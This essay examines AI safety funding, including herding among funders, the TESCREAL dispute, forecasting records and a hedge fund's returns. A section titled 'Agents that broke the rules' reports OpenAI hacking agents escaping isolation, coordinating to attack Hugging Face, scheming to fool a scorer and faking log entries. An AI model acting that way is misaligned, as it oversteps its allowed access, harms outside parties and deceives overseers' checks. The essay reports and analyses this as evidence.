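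If the founder agrees, Coefficient will also refer good for-profit proposals to investors who care about safety when the proposals don't suit Coefficient itself. This division of labour makes sense if the investors fund companies that can support themselves and leave Coefficient's money for work that nobody will buy. The largest awards could also change what founders choose to build. A team hoping for $150 million, the size of Goodfire's last round, may no longer need to promise investors a product.

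### Is it just security software?

A sceptic could fairly say that "AI safety" has become a flattering name for the ordinary security software that WitnessAI sells, but its chief executive openly calls the company an "AI security vendor".

McCormick says he almost never uses the term "AI safety" with investors, because many of them associate it with "tinfoil hat" worries about superintelligence. Large venture firms become interested when he talks instead about tools that make models easier to steer, or about insurance for companies that use AI. So at least one fund sells what it considers safety work under more ordinary names, which is the opposite of what the sceptic suspects. The company that uses the word "safety" most prominently, Safe Superintelligence, sells no security software. A sceptic would do better to ask why investors should call it a safety company rather than another lab trying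 to build superintelligence.

The funds' better reply is that the same work can serve both purposes. Alice's attempts to break a model before release can reveal dangerous as well as embarrassing behaviour. Goodfire's researchers will watch OpenAI's models during training for signs of unexpected behaviour, which is much closer to what people worried about superintelligence want than a filter on a bank's chatbot. The results will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

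Kutcher and McCormick both say safety products also help businesses adopt AI they would otherwise be afraid to use. McCormick points out that an AI agent needs access to a company's code and private data to be really useful. A security product that persuades a business to grant this access may make each agent safer while increasing the total danger, an effect its maker doesn't advertise. McCormick believes competition has made it almost impossible to slow AI down. If so, businesses will adopt it anyway and should do so with better protection. Someone who thinks fear is still slowing adoption has more reason to worry about products that remove it.

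Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company would put safety first, because the safe choice is often also profitable. Goodfire's managers turned down a sale to OpenAI because they thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. Staying independent also leaves OpenAI's rivals free to use Goodfire's tools, so either profit or safety could explain the decision. The two motives would clearly conflict only if a lab offered Goodfire more than it could ever earn on its own.

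## Does the money follow fashion and friendship?

Many of the people who give and receive money for AI safety have read the same essays and attended the same conferences, and a few have shared a house. Open Philanthropy disclosed several such ties when it made its grant to OpenAI. Critics conclude that funders give to their friends and to whatever ideas the group is currently enthusiastic about. Venture capitalists face similar criticism, but economists can test it in their case because they can see which start-ups succeeded.

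### Why copying can be rational

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explained why a manager might copy another manager's investment against his own judgement. In their model, some managers are good at spotting promising projects and others are not, and nobody knows which are which. Employers judge each manager by what he does and how the project turns out, and he cares what they think of him.

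Suppose half of all managers are good and half of all projects succeed. A good manager's impression of a project is right 80 per cent of the time, and two good managers always get the same impression. A poor manager's impression is no better than a coin toss. One manager likes a project and invests. The second has a bad impression of it, which exactly cancels out the first manager's good one, so he thinks success and failure equally likely. If employers assume that both managers act on their own impressions, they will put the chance that the second one is good at:

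| | Project succeeds | Project fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| He invests too | 65% | 46% |
| He declines | 13% | 53% |

The manager can expect an average rating of 55.5 per cent if he invests and 33 per cent if he declines. Employers treat agreement between managers as a sign that both are good, because good managers see the same thing. Being wrong alone would ruin his rating, but it would fall only a little if the other manager was wrong too. He would gain by copying even if he thought the project had only a 20 per cent chance of success. Once employers realise that he always copies, they learn nothing from his choice and leave his rating at 50 per cent, which is still higher than the 33 per cent he could expect by declining. Ottaviani and Sørensen later showed, in a comment on the paper, that managers can have a reason to copy even if good managers' impressions are not correlated in this way.

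People also copy because they learn from each other's choices, which Devenow and Welch (1996) call a cascade. If five investors have backed a company, a sixth may sensibly conclude that they know something she doesn't, ignore her own doubts and invest. But the fourth and fifth may have reasoned the same way, so all six investments could rest on what two or three people knew.

Some evidence suggests that professional investors influence each other. Investment Executive's *Money managers influence one another* describes Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Jeremy Stein's study of fund managers who buy listed shares. When managers at other firms in the same city increased their holdings of a stock by 1 per cent, a manager's own holdings of it rose by roughly 0.2 per cent. The managers could have been copying each other or hearing the same local news.

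Moskovitz and Tallinn can't lose their jobs for backing the wrong research group, so Scharfstein and Stein's model fits them less well than it fits the staff and advisers who choose grants for them. Cascades are a more obvious danger for donors. Huw Price began to take AI risk seriously because Tallinn did, so anyone who treated the two men's views as independent was counting some of the same evidence twice.

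### Hot markets

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) asked whether investors choose worse companies when money is plentiful. They took 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2004, and followed them until the end of 2010. By then 27 per cent had gone bankrupt. The failure rate rises to 55 per cent if it includes companies that had stayed private for more than five years without a new funding round.

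Start-ups that received their first funding in busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that reached the stock market were worth more when they listed, and successful ones obtained more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

Counting failures isn't enough to tell risky choices from bad ones, so the size of the successes matters too. Suppose 5 of 20 start-ups fail in a quiet year and 8 of 20 in a boom. Investors in the boom were probably taking bigger risks if their best company is worth three times as much as the quiet year's best, but probably choosing badly if it is worth half as much. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found signs that careless newcomers invest during booms, but also that the same investors take bigger risks in booms than at other times, especially the most experienced ones. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that during booms investors still back everything they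 would have backed before, "plus new, more radical things".

A new technology might attract money and also be unusually risky, in which case the money would not be the cause of the risk-taking. To address this, the researchers used the sums that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, but many of their backers set a single budget for buyouts and venture capital. When that budget grows, venture firms get more money for reasons that have little to do with the start-ups available. The result held up, which suggests that plentiful money itself makes investors bolder. That conclusion depends on the assumption that buyout fundraising does not predict what inventors will come up with two years later.

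AI safety is in a hot market, since donors expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. A rise in failed grants would therefore be poor evidence that donors had become careless. But research groups have no stock market value, so it will also be hard to show that the best new grants made up for the rest.

### Useful contacts and costly friends

Investors benefit from knowing people. Hochberg, Ljungqvist and Lu (2007) measured how well connected American venture firms were by looking at which firms had funded companies together. The better-connected firms sold or took public a larger proportion of their companies. Good contacts may bring better deals and advice, although success also attracts contacts.

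Friendship may be less useful. In *The Cost of Friendship*, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016) found that venture capitalists who shared an ethnic, educational or career background were more likely to invest together, and that these investments were less likely to succeed. Perhaps the investors questioned each other less, or accepted weaker companies because they enjoyed working together. If grants work the same way, a funder should want advisers who know the field well but don't all come from the same part of it.

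Sociologists of expectations study a slower kind of influence, in which promises about a technology attract the money and people that help to fulfil them. The usual example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chip makers treated it as a timetable, and each invested to keep up because it expected its rivals to. Such a forecast comes true only partly because the forecaster understood the technology. Predictions that AI will soon be very capable can also fulfil themselves. Predictions of disaster may do the opposite, because people who believe them try to prevent the disaster, and if they succeed, the prediction will look foolish.

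### Forums, forecasts and prizes

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how beliefs spread within AI safety, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It begins with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club and follows online debates about the future of AI. She decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends her spare time reading safety papers on the community's forums.

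Each step is reasonable, but the student could reach an influential job having heard the case for worrying about AI almost entirely from people who accept it. The notes to a podcast with Ahmed, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency*, describe the community as sustained by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency". For example, forecasts that powerful AI is close encourage donors to pay for more forecasting, often by people from the same circle. That doesn't make the forecasts wrong, and climate scientists also train, review and hire each other.

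Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in depth, so their paper can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Roytburg and Miller's study of conference papers found that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, while 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics specialists. On this measure, ethics researchers, who complain that AI safety is insular, are nearly as insular themselves. Five per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two groups.

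A funder cannot easily tell how much weight to give agreement within such a group. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, employers think better of two managers who agree, because good managers see the same truth. But people who have read the same forum for ten years will also agree, whether or not what they read there is true.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what they thought would happen with AI, which research would most reduce the risk of extinction, and what mistakes the field had made. The experts were supposed to answer from their own understanding without deferring to others, and they were more divided than an outsider might expect. Funders disagree too, as SFF's recommenders did about MIRI. But most of these disagreements are over how to respond to the danger, and everyone involved has already decided that it deserves a great deal of money.

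Independent checks would help correct shared mistakes, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. One person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Researchers worried about extinction built much of their field outside universities, and Transformer suggests that this freed them from academia's baggage but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. Without outside checks, a funder has more reason to rely on what people she trusts think of the researcher.

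### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued in 2024 that shared ideology explains both the race to build powerful AI and the spending on safety. Their paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal First Monday as Ahmed's. The issue's editors believe that a small group of industrialists limits what can be said in mainstream computer science publications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*.

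Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four share an interest in improving human beings through technology, settling space or creating minds greater than ours. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a DAIR page summarising their paper, they trace the values behind the pursuit of general AI to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build such AI. They argue that this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to give up on general AI and build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers know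 how to test.

The history of the early funders partly supports them. Thiel and Tallinn both gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and invested in DeepMind. The reading list on DAIR's page also points to a $665 million gift from one cryptocurrency magnate, Vitalik Buterin, to the Future of Life Institute. A few people with unusual ideas about the future clearly had a large influence on which organisations got started.

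*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, a writer close to effective altruism, is the fullest reply. Brennan accepts that the label identifies premises that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that AI will be one of the most important technologies in history, but argues that people can share premises without sharing an ideology. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, yet they disagree about how to govern. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to settle space or enhance the human body.

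Torres also objects to the thought experiments that these movements enjoy, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh the certain death of people alive today. Brennan answers that moral philosophers have always discussed repugnant cases, and that there is little evidence of anyone acting on these. Large effective altruist funders still spend heavily on people alive now. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts, because someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of future generations, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change.

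Brennan is right that the factual question matters most, but people influence each other's factual beliefs, and a community that discusses superintelligence every day may come to think it more likely than the evidence warrants. The eugenics argument is weaker. DAIR's reading list includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, but that history doesn't make averages unreliable. An idea's disreputable origin is a reason to look for inherited prejudices, but it isn't evidence about whether a very capable machine would be dangerous.

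The argument also explains less about money than about ideas. Investors who shared these ideas supplied only a tiny part of what Anthropic raised before it went public, and the other investors needed only to believe that AI would be profitable. Ideology may help explain why some labs exist, but without investors who expected a profit, they would have stayed small.

### A year of benchmarks

A brief October 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's public grant database looked like evidence of fashion inside the field. It found about $28 million in technical AI safety grants so far that year. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, received 68 per cent of the money. The remaining third went to everything else, including attempts to understand models from the inside or to train them to be honest.

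The database was incomplete. Coefficient's own figure for technical research in the whole of 2024 is $46 million. The analysis counted 68% × $28 million = $19 million for evaluations, which leaves $18 million that it may have missed:

- If none of the missing money was for evaluations, their share was 19 ÷ 46 = 41 per cent.
- If all of it was, their share was 37 ÷ 46 = 80 per cent.

Even 41 per cent would be a large share for one approach. But in late 2023 Open Philanthropy had called for proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, so many of the grants probably came from that one call.

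The decision to spend heavily on tests of AI models looks more like a response to evidence than to fashion. Before about 2022, such tests had little to measure. By 2024, millions of people were using capable models and governments were setting up institutes to test them. A funder who had worried for years about untestable arguments could reasonably spend heavily on tests as soon as they became possible.

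Evaluations also suit a funder with too few staff, because a grantmaker can check that a benchmark was delivered on time without understanding a difficult theory. Benchmarks are convenient for researchers too. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. It argues that benchmarks and simulated users save time and money but can fail to measure the harm that matters, which may require studying real people. Technical researchers tended to value studies of real people less than the other participants did. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". Most of the participants came through one conference, so the survey may not represent the whole field, but it suggests that researchers would have offered funders plenty of benchmarks even if nobody had been following a trend.

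One funder's grants can't show whether funders copy each other. That would require comparing when several funders started funding evaluations and checking whether each had its own reasons. Open Philanthropy soon broadened its interests. In early 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research, with about $40 million to spend, and its largest grant in 2026 was for Resolution's work on alignment. These changes could also be seen as following fashion, but a funder that never changed its priorities would be open to more serious criticism.

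### Good Ventures withdraws

In 2024 Open Philanthropy's main donor, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, stopped funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had been recommending to it. These included building the rationalist community, research on whether digital minds could suffer, and some work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend such projects to other donors.

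Moskovitz mostly cited concerns about reputation and attention, and did not claim to have learned that the work was ineffective. He said that a donor has to think about and defend a controversial grant as well as fund it, and he wanted other donors to share that responsibility. This is close to what Scharfstein and Stein describe, since a donor whose grant goes wrong will also attract less blame if others made the same one.

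A funder can reasonably consider reputation if one embarrassing grant makes its other grantees less effective. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had worried that MIRI's way of communicating was putting researchers off the whole subject. But a donor's own comfort is not evidence about what reduces the danger from AI, and people outside the foundation can't tell how much of the decision was about effectiveness and how much about comfort.

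The foundation also avoided some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. A senior Open Philanthropy staff member said that this made little practical difference, because his team had searched for such projects for years and found few good ones, and other donors had millions of dollars for them. A critic replied that people who expect a refusal don't start organisations, so the policy may have caused the shortage. Both could be right, because the staff member saw the proposals that arrived but nobody can count the ones that people never wrote.

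Moskovitz's withdrawal counts against the simplest form of the charge, that funders just back their friends. He had supported rationalist groups for years, and many of his advisers knew the groups' leaders well, but he stopped anyway. But in 2026 he joined the main round of SFF, which had continued to fund rationalist groups such as MIRI.

Other funders did not withdraw with him. One of SFF's recommenders roughly estimated in 2024 that groups in the abandoned areas could now reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get any. SFF responded to the new gaps by giving over $19 million in that round instead of the planned $5 million to $15 million. If SFF had simply copied the largest funder, it would have given these groups less. The recommender also published the argument on a forum, where it moved money away from the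 consensus in at least one case. A reader replied that it had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares so they could donate more.

### From a small circle to bad judgement

It is well documented that most of the money comes from a few sources, that many funders learned about AI risk from the same writers, and that funders often know the people they support. Critics infer that the money is badly spent, which these facts alone do not establish. New fields usually start as networks of acquaintances because nobody else is interested at first, and in 2015 a grantmaker who refused to fund anyone she knew would have had hardly anybody left to fund.

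Defenders also say the funders support their critics. Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest paid sceptics, and a member of its staff once published a list of employees and grantees who had criticised AI companies, though he had to withdraw the names of some people who had never received its money. But it is easier for grantees to criticise an AI company than to criticise their donor. One critic suspected that publicly attacking Moskovitz would make a grant less likely, which is plausible but hard to prove. Critics can get money elsewhere, though much less of it. DAIR, for example, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others.

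New donors give applicants more chances after a refusal. In late 2024 the same critic estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 per cent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, though the staff member disputed this estimate. By 2025 other donors were supplying about a fifth of the money that Open Philanthropy directed. But new donors add less independent judgement if they rely on the same advisers as the old ones. Many will need advice, and the people best qualified to give it mostly come from the existing circle.

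It is easier to investigate whether friendship distorts the grants than whether the grants make AI safer. Before deciding on a grant, a funder could record how well its staff know the applicant, as some already do when they disclose conflicts of interest. A few years later, it could ask researchers from outside its social circle to score the finished work with the names removed. In a small field, these reviewers would sometimes guess who wrote it, and they might undervalue work that only insiders understand. But if friends' projects consistently scored worse than strangers' projects with similar grants, that would be good evidence that the funder had been too easy on its friends.

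## Has the evidence caught up with the arguments?

When Jaan Tallinn made his first donation in 2009, nobody could test the claims that had persuaded him. Researchers have since tested some of the main claims that he and later funders backed, with mixed results.

| Claim | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will become far more capable, sooner than most people expect | Tested and supported so far |
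| Capable AI agents will sometimes pursue a goal in ways their instructions don't allow | Tested and supported, though not every part of the argument |
| MIRI's main research programme will show how to build AI that people can trust | MIRI tried and gave up |
| AI will help untrained people make biological weapons | Tested once on a large scale, with models from mid-2025, and not supported |
| AI will improve itself faster and faster | Not observed |
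| AI could cause human extinction | Untested |

### Progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers offered prizes for accuracy and hoped that discussion would bring the two groups closer to agreement, but it mostly didn't. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

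The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, including four about what AI would be able to do. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
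| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, but not technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. The people who had told funders since the 2000s to take fast AI progress seriously were therefore right about something that good forecasters still doubted in 2022.

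The tournament gives little reason to trust the experts about extinction, even though they worried more about it and were less wrong about AI. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found, and there was almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of the long-term risks. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Four questions about AI are also too few to show which group understands it better.

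In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a new panel of 339 experts, which it surveys roughly every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The two groups now roughly agree about timing, and the superforecasters are no longer the more sceptical. This doesn't show that they agree about whether such AI will be dangerous, and both dates are much later than the ones many AI safety funders now plan for.

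### Agents that broke the rules

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could break into software. Each agent had to use a known weakness in a target program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

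Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. They therefore started large joint projects to fool the scorer, although OpenAI had never set up such a check. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

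This is strong evidence for part of the old argument, Omohundro's claim about shared intermediate goals. Hundreds of these agents, which had many different tasks, sought the same access and information without being told to. Conflicting instructions are also a less plausible explanation than in earlier laboratory tests, because many agents recorded that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Nobody had designed the test to provoke this behaviour, either.

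The incident fits less well with self-preservation, Omohundro's best-known example. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Some may have thought they had nothing to lose. One agent recruited another by pointing out that it could no longer score anyway. But Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help other agents, which the argument about a single machine with a single goal did not predict.

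The incident is also far from a case of a machine setting out to harm people. When the agents discussed altering the records of their own actions, their aim was to deceive the scorer, and the investigators found no case in which they aimed to deceive humans. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries, apparently small tests. More elaborate fakes would be harder to find, so the investigators could not rule them out. The agents' assignment was to break into software, so the incident is weaker evidence of how an agent would behave on a task such as accounting.

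The cause of the behaviour is also unclear. The investigation did not cover how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry, which could take weeks or months, should examine whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The incident supports the old argument less than it seems to if the cause was a fault in OpenAI's training that other developers can easily avoid, and more if each new round of training tends to produce something similar.

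The investigators had about 1,300 very long records to read and left much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* calls these terms extremely restrictive and asks for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. One of the three investigators works for Redwood, which depends heavily on money from people who already believe in the danger. That might affect how the investigators interpret an agent's motives, but whether the break-in happened does not depend on their interpretation, and Hugging Face has published its own account.

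### MIRI's verdict on itself

The early funders also backed the claim that particular people could do something about the danger. In 2017, MIRI began looking for a practical way to build advanced AI without the usual machine learning methods. It hoped that people could then understand the system and give it the right goals. This research became MIRI's largest programme, and MIRI kept most of it secret.

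In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Soares did not know whether they had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and the same update announced a $563,000 award from SFF.

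An organisation has little reason to exaggerate its own failure, so the verdict is probably right. But because the work was secret, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is correct, and other researchers can't learn much from the attempt. The verdict also covers only this project, and MIRI was still publishing research in the more abstract tradition that Open Philanthropy's reviewers assessed in 2016.

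The failure is no reason to worry less about AI. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about nearly everybody else's proposals for making AI safe, and they gave up partly because they thought their own work was too slow for the time they expected to have. In a later strategy update, MIRI said that it should drop any old belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. Its critics expected less in 2012, when Karnofsky complained that the institute avoided tests it might fail. But MIRI was still the one deciding whether it had been wrong.

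### Beginners in a laboratory

Funders have also paid for work on the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. For a long time, the evidence came mostly from written tests. In early 2025, one OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). This result doesn't show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the practical work.

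Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They were randomly assigned access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

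Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and superforecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it, so they overestimated both how much the AI would help and how much beginners could do without it. The same kinds of people had underestimated AI's scores on written tests, so those scores could easily have misled a funder who relied on them to judge the danger in a laboratory.

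With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The result is consistent with anything from AI reducing the success rate by three quarters to AI making success 2.6 times as likely. There were signs that AI helped modestly. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the tasks. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any one AI model.

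One of the researchers, writing for METR, says the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The result does not show what later models can do. The participants may also have used the AI poorly, since 40 per cent of those with access never sent it a picture of their work. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that beginners are the wrong people to study, because the worst disasters would more likely come from experts using AI.

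That may be right, but it will be much harder to test, because skilled teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Still, people who worry about AI would surely have cited a large effect on beginners as evidence for their view, so they should count the absence of one against that view, though only a little because the trial was imprecise.

### Self-improvement and extinction

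The argument about self-improving machines first convinced Tallinn. AI now does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make this estimate.

The argument also requires each improvement to make the next one come faster, without people supplying ever more money, chips and ideas. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of how capable the best models are, and found in September 2026 that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI had begun to drive its own progress, that yearly gain should have been growing. The effect might still be too small or too recent to show up in the index, and a feedback loop can look like steady progress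 at first. The evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes the argument, and Tallinn still can't test it for errors.

None of these results comes close to settling whether AI could cause extinction, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the Hugging Face incident was twice as likely to happen if AI will eventually cause extinction as if it won't. The factor of two is invented, but the rule for using it is standard. Anyone who accepts it should double their odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't:

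- The median expert in the 2022 tournament would move from 3 per cent to 5.8 per cent.
- The median superforecaster would move from 0.38 per cent to 0.76 per cent.

Both would be more worried, but the expert's estimate would still be nearly eight times the superforecaster's. Bringing both close to certainty would take a great deal of such evidence. They would also have to agree on the factor, and one person might assign a factor of ten to an incident that another assigns barely more than one. Each year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for the sceptics, though it would be stronger if anyone had predicted a catastrophe by now.

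### Is profit evidence?

Some funders, such as Anthropic's early investors, have made a lot of money from their ideas about AI. People often treat these profits as proof that the ideas were right. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is a good case to examine because he published his ideas first.

In his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner extrapolated recent trends in computing power and the efficiency of AI methods. He concluded that AI might match human researchers by about 2027 and could then rapidly improve itself. He expected the race to build it to require enormous quantities of chips and electricity. He also warned that nobody knew how to reliably control AI much smarter than people, and that the leading labs were badly protected against spies.

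The fund started later that year. *Situational Awareness LP* (kiankyars, 2026) notes that Aschenbrenner's website lists the fund's anchor investors as Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. According to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), Aschenbrenner's partner in the fund was Carl Shulman, whose reasoning had helped to change Karnofsky's mind about AI risk. Fortune (2026) describes the fund's strategy as a bet that electricity and computing power would run short. The fund mostly avoided betting on who would build the best AI.

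Much of this part of the essay has held up. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that American data centres' use of grid power grew by 22 per cent in 2025, and that Meta ordered ten gas plants for a single site. These facts support the essay better than the fund's profits do, because anyone can compare them directly with what Aschenbrenner wrote.

### What the filings leave out

Outsiders mostly follow the fund through Form 13F, which large American investment managers must file every quarter to list their holdings at the quarter's end. It covers shares listed in the United States and options on them. It leaves out most foreign shares, stakes in private companies, bets against a company made by selling borrowed shares, and the fund's debts. Managers have 45 days to file it, so they may have sold everything on it by the time it appears.

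The fund's total in these filings rose from $5.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.7 billion three months later. BitcoinMiningStock found that the shares and the options to buy them had slipped from $5.5 billion to $5.2 billion, and the other $8.5 billion was put options on chip companies. Put options gain value when share prices fall, so these were protection against a fall, or a bet on one, rather than a bigger bet on the boom. They also inflated the total, because the form counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers, though the option itself usually costs far less.

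The filings gave little warning of what happened in July 2026, when AI shares dropped and the fund's banks demanded more security for their loans. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* describes the fund's account of its losses. Two of the largest were on SK Hynix and Kioxia, memory chip makers that trade mainly in Seoul and Tokyo and whose shares fell by 55 to 65 per cent. Shares in software companies the fund had bet against rose by as much as 50 per cent. The fund had to sell about $16 billion of shares at once.

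Accounts of how much it had borrowed differ. Mint says that for every dollar of its investors' money, the fund held $1.60 of shares and had bet $1 against others. If the shares it held fell by 30 per cent and the ones it had bet against rose by 19 per cent, it would lose:

(1.6 × 30%) + (1 × 19%) = 67%

That matches the loss the fund reported for July. The German article says instead that the fund had about $4 of shares for every dollar of investors' money. At that level, a 25 per cent fall in the shares would have wiped out the investors.

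### The returns

The fund returned 47 per cent after fees in the first half of 2025, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies returned about 6 per cent, according to ForkLog. For the whole year the fund returned 193 per cent, far more than the roughly 40 per cent rise in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks American-listed chip makers.

It then gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026 and lost 65 per cent in the third quarter. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) calculates that an investment of £100 grew to £539 and then shrank to about £189, so the fund was still up 88.5 per cent for the year at the end of September. During the July fall, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost a little over 10 per cent.

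Whether this is a success depends on when an investor joined. Someone who put in $100 at the start of 2025 would have had $100 × 2.93 × 1.885 = $552 by the end of September 2026. Someone who backed the same forecast about AI with $100 at the end of June 2026 would have had $35 by then.

The fund had repaid its loans and was buying again by September. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) lists $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, as the fund's largest holding at the end of that month. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that every disclosed holding had fallen by mid-November. SharonAI fell by 58 per cent in October alone. A fund that tracks American chip shares fell by 16 per cent in the month to mid-November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness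 Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*. The September figure of 88.5 per cent excludes these falls. It also excludes any change in the fund's private stakes, which made up about 30 per cent of its portfolio after Anthropic's listing, as Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* notes. The largest of these stakes was in Anthropic.

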